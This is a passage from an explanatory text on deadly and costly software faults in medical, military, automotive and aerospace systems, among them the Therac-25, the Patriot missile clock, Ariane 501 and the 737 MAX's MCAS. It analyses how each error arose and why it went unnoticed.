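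The formula was sound, and the online version of QRISK2 was correct. In a letter from NHS England to family doctors, which the magazine *Pulse* published as *In full*, Geddes explained that the mistakes did not affect scores when doctors cleared the form and typed in the details themselves. Automatic entry saved doctors time, but nobody looked at each fact as it was entered. Scores may have been wrong from 2009 until TPP found the problem in April 2016. TPP then asked doctors to stop using the calculator, and had corrected it by early June.

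These announcements did not include an official total of affected patients. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, spoke only of a "limited number". Geddes estimated that an average practice using SystmOne might need to review up to around 100 patients. Some of those patients may not have been harmed.

MHRA (2016) concluded that scores could have been too high or too low, and that the overall risk to the affected patients was low. Tests reported by Geddes gave some support to the finding of low risk, since the average difference between old and new scores was fairly small. But even a small error can affect treatment if it moves a score across the treatment threshold. From 2014, official guidance recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk above 10 per cent if changes in lifestyle did not help. An error that turned 10.5 per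 cent into 9.5 could therefore mean that a patient was not offered the drug. Before 2014 the threshold was 20 per cent, so the patients whose treatment could be affected were those with scores near 20 per cent.

Doctors could not tell who had missed treatment just by comparing the old and new scores, because the new scores used current information and part of any rise came from ageing or new illness. For patients already on statins, the drug had lowered the cholesterol reading, and with it the new score. The regulator's conclusion is reasonable for the affected patients as a group, but it does not show whether a particular patient had a heart attack that a correct score would have helped to prevent.

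### The Panama radiotherapy accident

Between August 2000 and March 2001, 28 cancer patients in Panama received radiotherapy planned with a method that could roughly double the dose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent experts at the government's request. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reconstructs the accident step by step.

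The Instituto Oncológico Nacional treated tumours with gamma rays from a cobalt source. Staff put shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. A planning program from Multidata, a company in St Louis, calculated how long to keep the beam on. Physicists traced the outline of each block separately on an electronic tablet. For plans that showed how the dose spread through the body, the program allowed at most four blocks in each beam.

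One of the doctors wanted such plans for treatments with five blocks. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation. The program then assumed slightly more scattered radiation than the patient would receive, so the dose was a few per cent too low. The physicists understood this and accepted it for the time being.

In August 2000 the staff found a way to enter all the blocks as though they were one, by tracing a loop along the inner edges of the blocks and then another along the outer edges. The method was quicker, so they also used it for treatments with only four blocks. The program calculated essentially the right treatment time when the loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the right time when both ran clockwise. Nobody had written the new procedure down, and staff traced the loops in opposite directions for some patients and in the same direction for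 others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor prescribes 2 gray (a unit of radiation dose) per session and the beam delivers 1 gray a minute to the tumour, so each session should last two minutes. If the program calculates four minutes instead, the patient receives 4 gray at every session for several weeks.

The program accepted the double loop because it did not check whether an outline made sense as a shape. In a letter to customers, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduced in NRC (2001), Multidata said the error occurred when the outline of a block crossed itself. Calculated times could then be 50 to 500 per cent too high. Multidata added that the direction of tracing made no difference, which seems to contradict the IAEA. The two accounts can be reconciled because a closed line that goes round twice in the same direction must cross itself, while one that goes round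 once in each direction need not.

Consultants from the MD Anderson Hospital in Texas reproduced the error but could not fully explain why a crossed outline produced a longer treatment time. They suspected that the program was leaving out scattered radiation. That would have made it underestimate how much radiation reached the tumour each minute and lengthen the treatment to compensate.

The screen showed no warning and displayed the same diagram of the blocks whether the entry was right or wrong, so a physicist who inspected the diagram would not have seen the error. Multidata pointed out that another view showed a solid line when an outline crossed itself, but that line also appeared with some correct outlines.

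A short calculation by hand would have exposed the error before the first treatment. So would a test with a water phantom, a tank of water that stands in for the patient while a detector measures the dose. The institute did neither for the new method. Its physicists assumed the calculation was correct and checked each other's work only for mistakes in copying the prescription and the computer's results into the patient's chart.

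In November 2000 doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because the charts matched the computer's figures. In February 2001 outside auditors tested the program and measured doses within 2.1 per cent of the prescription, but they used a single shielding block because nobody had told them about the new procedure. The physicists found the fault in March.

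By the time the IAEA's team arrived in May, eight of the 28 patients had died. The team judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of those deaths and cancer one, but could not determine the cause of the other two. Most of the 20 survivors' injuries were to the bowel, and the team expected about three quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal. The FDA later reported nine deaths, and still attributed five to radiation.

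While *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* blames the software, Multidata stressed the hospital's part in its first letter, pointing out that the manual stated the limit on blocks and recommended that users verify results by measurement. The FDA listed both the hospital's failure to verify its plans and the program's handling of the block data as contributing factors. Both were causes in the sense that either a program that rejected crossed outlines or a routine check by hand would have prevented the overdoses.

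Rejecting crossed outlines removes one fault, while an independent calculation can catch any fault that makes the treatment time badly wrong, including a typing mistake. The missing check was therefore the more serious gap in the hospital's defences. But the manual does little to excuse the software. The IAEA found that the manual gave no instructions on how to trace the outlines, and the physicists had no sign that their shortcut differed from an ordinary entry. Multidata shared the concern that its program had allowed the improper entry, and developed an update to reject it.

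### Screening for Down's syndrome in Sheffield

In 2000, a date error in a program at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield went unnoticed for almost five months, although nurses reported its effects within weeks. The hospital's own staff had written the program, which used a pregnant woman's age and blood measurements to estimate her chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. If the result was above a cut-off, usually between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300 in British hospitals, doctors offered amniocentesis, a test that gives a definite answer but carries a risk of miscarriage.

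From January 2000 the program got women's ages wrong because of the "millennium bug", which affected software that could not handle the change from 1999 to 2000. Many such programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could treat 2000 as 1900. *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009), a doctoral thesis that draws on the official inquiry, reports that 158 women at high risk received a low-risk result. Two of them had abortions late in pregnancy, and two gave birth to children with Down's syndrome. *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news report in The Independent on the same inquiry, gives about 150 wrong results, two abortions and four births. The women who received wrong results had less time to decide whether to have further tests and what to do about the result.

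In mid-January a nurse at another hospital gave the first warning, telephoning the laboratory to say that it was reporting too few high-risk pregnancies. She soon had firmer evidence. A woman over 35 had received a low-risk result, although the service counted all women of that age as high-risk. A member of the laboratory staff checked with the colleague who had tested the program for the date change, and that colleague said all was well. The laboratory did not record the complaint. From late April a midwife at a third hospital telephoned with the same concern, at first without success.

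Staff finally became suspicious of the program in May, when a technician corrected the dates of birth on two women's reports, one by a couple of years, and the calculated risks stayed the same. Several days later, one of the program's original developers examined it and found and corrected the fault within 37 minutes.

No other British hospital used the program for this purpose, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, so nobody elsewhere could have found the fault first.

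### Why a plausible wrong number is hard to catch

Users notice a crash at once because it interrupts their work, but they can miss a wrong answer that looks normal. The HP-35 calculator had both kinds of error. Before it went on sale, Hewlett-Packard lent a prototype to Frederick Terman, a dean of engineering at Stanford. When he entered the tangent of 90 degrees, which is infinite, the program divided by zero and the display began to blink. Cochran fixed this before the launch. The error that turned 2.02 into 2 produced an ordinary-looking number, and calculators with that error reached thousands of customers.

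Chozos calls wrong medical results "false yet plausible" when they look believable on their own. He cites a study by Goldschmidt and Lent in which about three quarters of laboratory errors were likely to give results within the normal range. A doctor who sees one such result has no reason to question it. Someone needs other information to notice the mistake, such as a second calculation, the patient's symptoms or a long run of results.

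The Sheffield figures give a rough idea of how many weeks without a high-risk result would suggest a fault. About 4,000 women at nine hospitals had the test during the affected period, and at least 158 of them, about 4 per cent, should have received a high-risk result. If the hospitals were equally busy, each saw about 22 results a week. Even with a perfect program, the chance of a hospital seeing no high-risk result in a given week would be 0.96 to the power of 22, or about 40 per cent, so one such week would give a nurse there little reason to suspect a fault. The chance of five such weeks in a row would be about 1 per cent.

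The laboratory handled about 200 results a week from all nine hospitals. The chance of a week with no high-risk results was less than one in 3,000. The fault may have let some high-risk results through, which would have made the pattern harder to see, but the laboratory still had much better evidence than any nurse did.

The Sheffield hospital also had more reasons to dismiss the evidence. Its staff had tested the program for the date change, and the service had run for about 12 years. Chozos cites work by Klein and colleagues suggesting that expertise can help people notice a problem but can also make them confident in dismissing one. When the results looked odd, staff assumed that the mix of women using the service had changed.

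## Errors of timing, counting and memory in control software

People have less chance to question a wrong number in control software than one on a calculator, because the software sends its numbers straight to a beam, a throttle or a brake. Faults of timing, counting and memory are especially hard to find in such software. The same command can work thousands of times and then injure someone because of when it arrived or how long the machine had been running.

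### How the Therac-25 worked

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. Leveson and Turner could not question the programmer or obtain the manufacturer's software development records, so parts of their account are inferred.

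Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the machine and installed 11 of them. Each had two treatment modes. For shallow tumours it used a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it fired a much stronger beam at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of the electron mode.

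A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the machine was not supposed to fire in that position. The main hazard was a beam at X-ray strength with no target or filter in front of it.

Makers of such machines traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks. AECL replaced many of them with software checks. A single programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the program for an earlier machine.

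A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, or 2 gray.

| Date and place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than at Yakima in 1987 | Needed surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
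| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 rads; AECL measured 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

The doses are rough estimates. Clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses, partly because the software started the beam at a different pulse rate on each machine.

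### A correction typed too quickly

At Tyler in March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed that the beam was ready. She turned it on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54".

The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons and had classified this stop as only a pause, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

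AECL later described the fault to the FDA. In outline, as Leveson and Turner explain it, the following happened inside the program:

1. When the operator first reached the bottom line of the screen, the part of the program that handled the keyboard marked data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine had meanwhile read the mode, "x", and looked up the beam settings for X-rays. It then began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
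3. A delay routine ran several times during those eight seconds. It was meant to check for corrections, but it did so only while a certain marker was on, and it switched the marker off at the end of its first run. From then on the program missed any correction.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were up. A separate routine read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
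5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found data entry marked as complete and moved on. It never read the new letter, so the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

The outcome of this race condition depended on whether the correction or the magnets finished first. The program apparently never compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. The dose sensors could not handle such a concentrated beam and read far too low, so the display indicated an underdose.

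Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the machine stopped with the same message. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took it out of use and worked with her to reproduce the fault. They found that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, so skilled operators were more likely than beginners to cause an overdose. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough, and an AECL engineer who tried to reproduce the fault the next day failed until Hager told him to hurry.

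AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath it. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made the company send another.

### A counter that returned to zero

The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different fault. The patient should have received 86 rads in all. An operator used the lamp to check the patient's position and then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable out of the lamp position, but the beam came on with the mirror still in its path.

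While the machine was getting ready, the program repeated a set-up routine several hundred times. A variable called Class3 determined whether another routine would check the turntable. The program skipped the check if Class3 was zero and ran it otherwise. To keep the variable above zero, the programmer had the set-up routine add 1 to it on every pass.

Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned the byte to 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner report that the operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, so the program did not detect that the turntable was in the wrong place.

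If the operator's timing were random and nothing else mattered, about one command in 256 would have led to an overdose. Overdoses were far rarer, so other conditions probably also had to be met. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed value above zero on each pass instead of incrementing it.

The counter fault and the data-entry fault were both execution errors, and ordinary testing was unlikely to find either. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of hospitals that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

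Nobody knows which faults caused the first three overdoses. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second one at Yakima. The symptoms fit, because in both cases the machine paused and recorded no dose while the patient felt burning. Leveson and Turner consider this speculation and think other undiscovered faults could have been responsible.

### The same fault on the Therac-20

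AECL had developed an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. It shared some software with the Therac-25, including the fault behind the Tyler deaths. The fault hurt nobody on the Therac-20.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, discovered why. The centre used a Therac-20 for teaching, and whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. After he heard about Tyler, Borger experimented and found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused the failures. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so they triggered the fault more often than trained staff.

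The Therac-20 had circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam independently of the computer and kept the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong. CGR and AECL had built the machine around an older model that could work without a computer, and had kept its safety equipment. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to include all of that equipment.

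Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that the safety of software depends on the machine it controls. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways too, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But the blown fuses are direct evidence that the fault occurred on the Therac-20 and that the circuits stopped it from reaching a patient.

The circuits' one disadvantage was that they made the fault look like a minor electrical problem. It had troubled the Chicago centre since the machine arrived, but nobody traced it to the software until after the deaths in Texas.

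### Why AECL dismissed the early reports

Within weeks of the first overdose, Tim Still, the physicist at the hospital in Marietta, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. The company later told the FDA that it had received no report of the injury before it received a lawsuit in March 1986. According to a colleague, Still said that AECL had official notice of the suit in November 1985.

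After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected one of the small switches that detected the turntable's position. Its engineers could not make the switch fail, and the company admitted to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause. It still redesigned the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

That claim contributed directly to the next misjudgement. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff considered the machine, her chemotherapy and the wires in her heating pad as possible causes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had ruled out an overdose because AECL had just improved the machine so much. AECL supported them in a letter of February 1986, giving two pages of reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator could have caused the burn and adding that there had apparently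 been no similar injuries. A month later, after the first Tyler overdose, AECL staff told Hager that they knew of no other overdoses, according to his account.

The company's confidence had several sources. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of Leveson's later work on the case, adds that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. The machine also made overdoses harder to notice because it displayed a low dose after delivering a high one. Operators were used to such readings, and one therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

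AECL's first refusal to believe a report is easier to excuse than its later ones. In June 1985 it had one odd question from a physicist, but by March 1986 it had known about the injury at Hamilton for months and had received a detailed complaint from Yakima. It apparently had no procedure for connecting these reports. Hospitals couldn't connect them either, because they heard about one another's accidents mostly through personal contacts.

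In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL install a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one. Such a device would very probably have prevented the last Yakima overdose, when the turntable was in the lamp position. It might not have prevented the Tyler deaths, because there the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam was too strong for that position.

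After the sixth overdose, the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. The final repairs included the position device and a circuit, separate from the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the added hardware and software protection would prevent another catastrophe.

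### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the missile wounded 97 more. A Patriot missile battery that was supposed to protect the nearby air base did not fire. This loss of protection was accidental, although the deaths were not accidental harm in the strict sense, because an enemy meant to cause them.

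*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that the Patriot's computer had calculated time inaccurately, and that the error grew for as long as the battery stayed switched on. GAO staff had interviewed the Army's software officials and examined the program and the machine instructions responsible.

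The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be, it had to convert this count into seconds, which means multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It begins

0.000110011001100110011…

and continues for ever. The Patriot's registers, the small stores in which it did its arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the computer had to cut the number short.

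GAO's figures match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places. The stored value is then 838,860 divided by 8,388,608, or about 0.099999905, which is too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock has counted 3,600,000 tenths, and the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

When the radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer calculated a region of sky, called the range gate, in which it should appear next. The computer ignored anything outside the gate. An error in the time shifted the gate away from the missile, as GAO calculated:

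| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column is the time error multiplied by the missile's speed, and it implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed of a Scud as approximately 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. The difference has no practical importance, because the Patriot lost its target once the gate had moved by half its size, which took only about 20 hours.

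The prediction depended on the time since the last radar detection. If the computer had converted the start and end of that interval in the same way, nearly all of the error would have cancelled out. Perhaps different parts of the program converted the time with different precision, but GAO does not discuss this.

Engineers had designed the Patriot to operate in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The fault hardly mattered under those conditions, because after four hours the gate for such an aircraft would be about 9 metres out. In Saudi Arabia the targets were more than twice as fast and the batteries stayed in place for days. The battery at Dhahran had run for over 100 hours without a restart.

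The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, Israeli crews sent data from their batteries showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Army officials could have calculated from this figure that the shift would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that other crews did not leave their systems on for so long.

The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock and taken at most 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

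The designers assumed from the start that a Patriot would operate for only a few hours in one place, so calling its fault a scope error does not rely on hindsight. The warning was the easiest missed opportunity, since telling crews to restart the system every eight hours would have kept the range gate on target. GAO's evidence convincingly explains why the battery did not fire, but it cannot show that a Patriot would have destroyed the Scud if fired.

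### The dispute over Toyota's throttles

Investigators established the causes of the Patriot and Therac-25 accidents by reproducing the faults or calculating their effects. In the dispute over Toyota, no one could do this for the crashes themselves. Drivers of several models complained of unwanted acceleration. In these cars, sensors measured the position of the accelerator pedal and a computer opened or closed the throttle, which regulates the engine's air supply. The question was whether the computer could open the throttle, or hold it open, against the driver's wishes.

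NASA engineers examined the system for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2011 they reported finding no electronic cause for the large throttle openings behind the most serious complaints. The regulator pointed instead to two mechanical causes, pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped the pedal. NASA's finding was good evidence against an electronic fault that occurs often or that a tester can easily provoke, but much weaker evidence against a rare one. NASA acknowledged in its report that failing to find a fault did not prove there was none.

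Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard Bookout v. Toyota, a case about a crash that killed a passenger. Michael Barr, an expert on embedded software, had studied Toyota's code for the plaintiffs. He described how a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle.

A car's control computer runs many tasks in turn and keeps a list in memory of which ones are active. If one bit in that list changes from 1 to 0, the computer can stop running one task while the others continue. If that task controls the throttle, the throttle may stay where it was and stop responding to the accelerator pedal, while the rest of the car appears to work normally.

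Toyota blamed the driver, but the jury found against the company. Barr's evidence could show that the code allowed a failure of this kind, but not that a bit had changed in that particular car on that day. The verdict does not settle this either, because a civil jury decides what is more likely than not on the evidence the two sides present.

The lack of any trace is only weak evidence that no such fault occurred, since ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A car that has had such a fault can start normally the next morning and pass every test. A trapped floor mat, by contrast, may still be under the pedal after the crash. Investigators who rely on what they can find afterwards therefore tend to find mechanical causes more often than electronic ones.

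Failing to reproduce a fault is also weak evidence that it is absent. AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54, and the hospital put it back into use four days before it fatally injured a second patient. Suppose a fault opens a car's throttle once in 100 million hours of driving. Engineers who test for 10,000 hours would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it, but a million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would produce about four cases annually.

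A missing trace fits equally well with a driver pressing the wrong pedal, which may also leave no trace, so it is not evidence of a software fault. Mats and sticking pedals are well-supported explanations for some of the incidents. Barr's mechanism is credible, but nobody has confirmed it for any particular crash. Only a record from a device independent of the throttle computer could have settled the cause. Leveson and Turner similarly say that without a record of the machine's internal state, nobody can tell whether a sensor, the software or a moving part failed in the Hamilton overdose.

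### Volvo's brakes in 2025

In June 2025 Volvo announced a software recall of some plug-in hybrid and electric cars that could lose their brakes on long descents. Volvo has identified the conditions that produce the fault. NHTSA put the number of vehicles at 11,469.

The fault appeared only in a mode that slows the car as soon as the driver lifts a foot from the accelerator. Volvo calls this mode "B" in hybrids and One Pedal Drive in electric cars. NHTSA warned owners that the brakes might stop working if a car in this mode coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds while the driver touched neither pedal. *Volvo Brake Failure Recall Involves 14,000 Vehicles* quotes a Volvo statement that pressing the brake pedal at that point "may remove braking functionality entirely".

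NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392*, which contains Volvo's description of the defect, gives a slightly shorter time of 1 minute and 30 seconds. It attributes the failure to a faulty software change that prevented brake pressure from building up. Drivers would get no warning beforehand.

NHTSA traced this regression to an over-the-air recall, in which a manufacturer sends new software to cars wirelessly. Volvo told dealers that the recall covered cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years, and older cars only if they had received a replacement brake control module. This suggests that some cars got the faulty software from a replacement module rather than from the wireless update.

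Like the Patriot's fault, this one took time to develop. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 1 minute and 40 seconds. A test driver who used a shorter slope or touched the brake every minute would never have encountered the fault. Owners who lived in the mountains could have encountered it on an ordinary drive.

Volvo's remedy was another software update, installed over the air or at a dealer. Its *Important Safety Recall* (2025), a letter dated 15 July, told owners about the problem and advised them to avoid the two driving modes until the repair. Carscoops, a motoring news site, reported that about 1,000 owners had still not installed the new software when NHTSA issued its warning. It also published one owner's account of losing the brakes and crashing after a software update.

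## Sound code used outside the conditions it was written for

A program that has worked well for years can become dangerous when people move it to a new machine or a new place, as the Army did with the Patriot, even if no one changes the code. The risk is greatest when engineers reuse a program on purpose, since they usually choose it for its good record.

### Why a good record can stop counting

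A successful flight shows that a program met its requirement under the conditions of that flight, but is no evidence about conditions that never occurred. In Jackson and Zave's terms, engineers who reuse the program keep the specification S but may change the environment properties E without noticing.

Suppose a number in an old rocket's software grows by 200 every second until the software stops calculating it 40 seconds after lift-off (these figures are invented). The number never exceeds 8,000, far below the largest value the program can store, 32,767. A hundred flights go well, and a thousand more would too, because the number can't get near the limit. If the same software is used on a new rocket where the number grows five times as fast, the number passes the limit 33 seconds into the first flight.

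If the old team had written down that the number must stay below 32,767, an engineer on the new rocket could have checked this in an afternoon. People often leave out such assumptions because they are obviously true of the machine they are working on. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report on a loss much like the invented one. It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

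### Ariane 501

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the launch sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. Nobody was aboard. The inquiry board's account of the cause is unusually certain because searchers recovered both guidance units, and engineers read the data stored in them and reproduced the failure in simulations.

The rocket had two guidance units, called inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. Their design, especially their software, was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

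Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by finding the vertical and north while the rocket stood still. This calculation served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane models, engineers had let it continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could resume without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. This proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

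The alignment code calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It stored the value as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The rest followed within about three seconds:

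1. At 36.7 seconds after the start of main-engine ignition, or about 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias in the backup unit became too large to convert. The unit registered an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
3. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read them as flight data.
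4. The main computer steered hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred, turning the nozzles of the boosters and then of the main engine as far as they would go.
5. The rocket swung to more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore the boosters away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to help keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no reference to this reasoning in the program itself. The project partners had agreed on the assumption, but the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers.

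The board also found that nobody had fully analysed what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off, even for Ariane 4. The code was therefore sound only in the sense that Ariane 4's flight path had kept the number too small to cause a failure.

The board concluded that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals matching Ariane 5's planned flight. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The project had also planned to include the real guidance units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already proven and partly because the test signals would not have been precise enough. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought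 a less precise test of the real equipment would have been better. It was clearly right about this fault, because an imprecise test would have been enough to detect a fivefold difference in speed.

### Why the identical backup did not help

Ariane's backup unit could have taken over if the main one had broken, but the two were identical, so the same overflow was bound to disable both at almost the same moment. A backup with separately written software might have kept working, though experiments have shown that separately written programs can contain the same mistakes.

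The instruction to shut down after any error rested on the same confidence in backups. It makes sense if an error means that the hardware has broken and a healthy unit can take over. The board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures, and noted that the instruction had shut down two healthy units. If the units had kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, the overflow would have disrupted only a calculation that nobody needed.

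The board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data, and that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed. It also wanted engineers to treat software as faulty until they had used the best accepted methods to show it was correct, whereas the project had assumed software was correct until it was shown to be faulty.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

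Ariane's software stayed the same when the rocket changed. On the 737 MAX, Boeing changed the role of a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which made the earlier safety assumptions about MCAS much harder to defend.

*Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose pointed too high. It extended an existing system that adjusted the aircraft's trim, and it pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds as well. Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS move the tail further each time it activated.

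This made a false activation far more dangerous. Pilots can correct a small unwanted movement of the tail, but a large one soon after take-off can put an aircraft into a dive with little height to recover. MCAS relied on a single sensor of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. That may have been tolerable when MCAS could move the tail only slightly, but it was a poor design once MCAS could move it further.

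On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair company in Florida, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated the angle sensor while refurbishing it, according to Indonesian findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The false reading triggered MCAS, and because the reading stayed wrong, MCAS could activate again after the pilots raised the nose. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* reports that the flight recorder showed the pilots struggling against a system that kept pushing the nose down.

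In March 2019, MCAS again responded to a false sensor reading, this time on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people. The two crashes together killed 346 people.

The causes fall into several groups:

| Kind of cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Software, in the narrow sense | Nothing that broke the specification: MCAS lowered the nose when the reading was high |
| Design | Reliance on one sensor, and wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond |
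| Information for pilots | Inadequate documentation of MCAS |
| Certification | Approval of an aircraft with these weaknesses |
| Maintenance and flight crew | A miscalibrated sensor that nobody detected, gaps in training and poor coordination in the cockpit |

Most of these entries come from the Indonesian final report, as summarised in AVweb's *Lion Air* and by Creedy. Design and certification problems have different remedies. Boeing could have compared two sensors and kept MCAS off when they disagreed. A regulator cannot redesign an aircraft, but it can require evidence that pilots will respond as the manufacturer assumes, and new evidence when the manufacturer extends a function.

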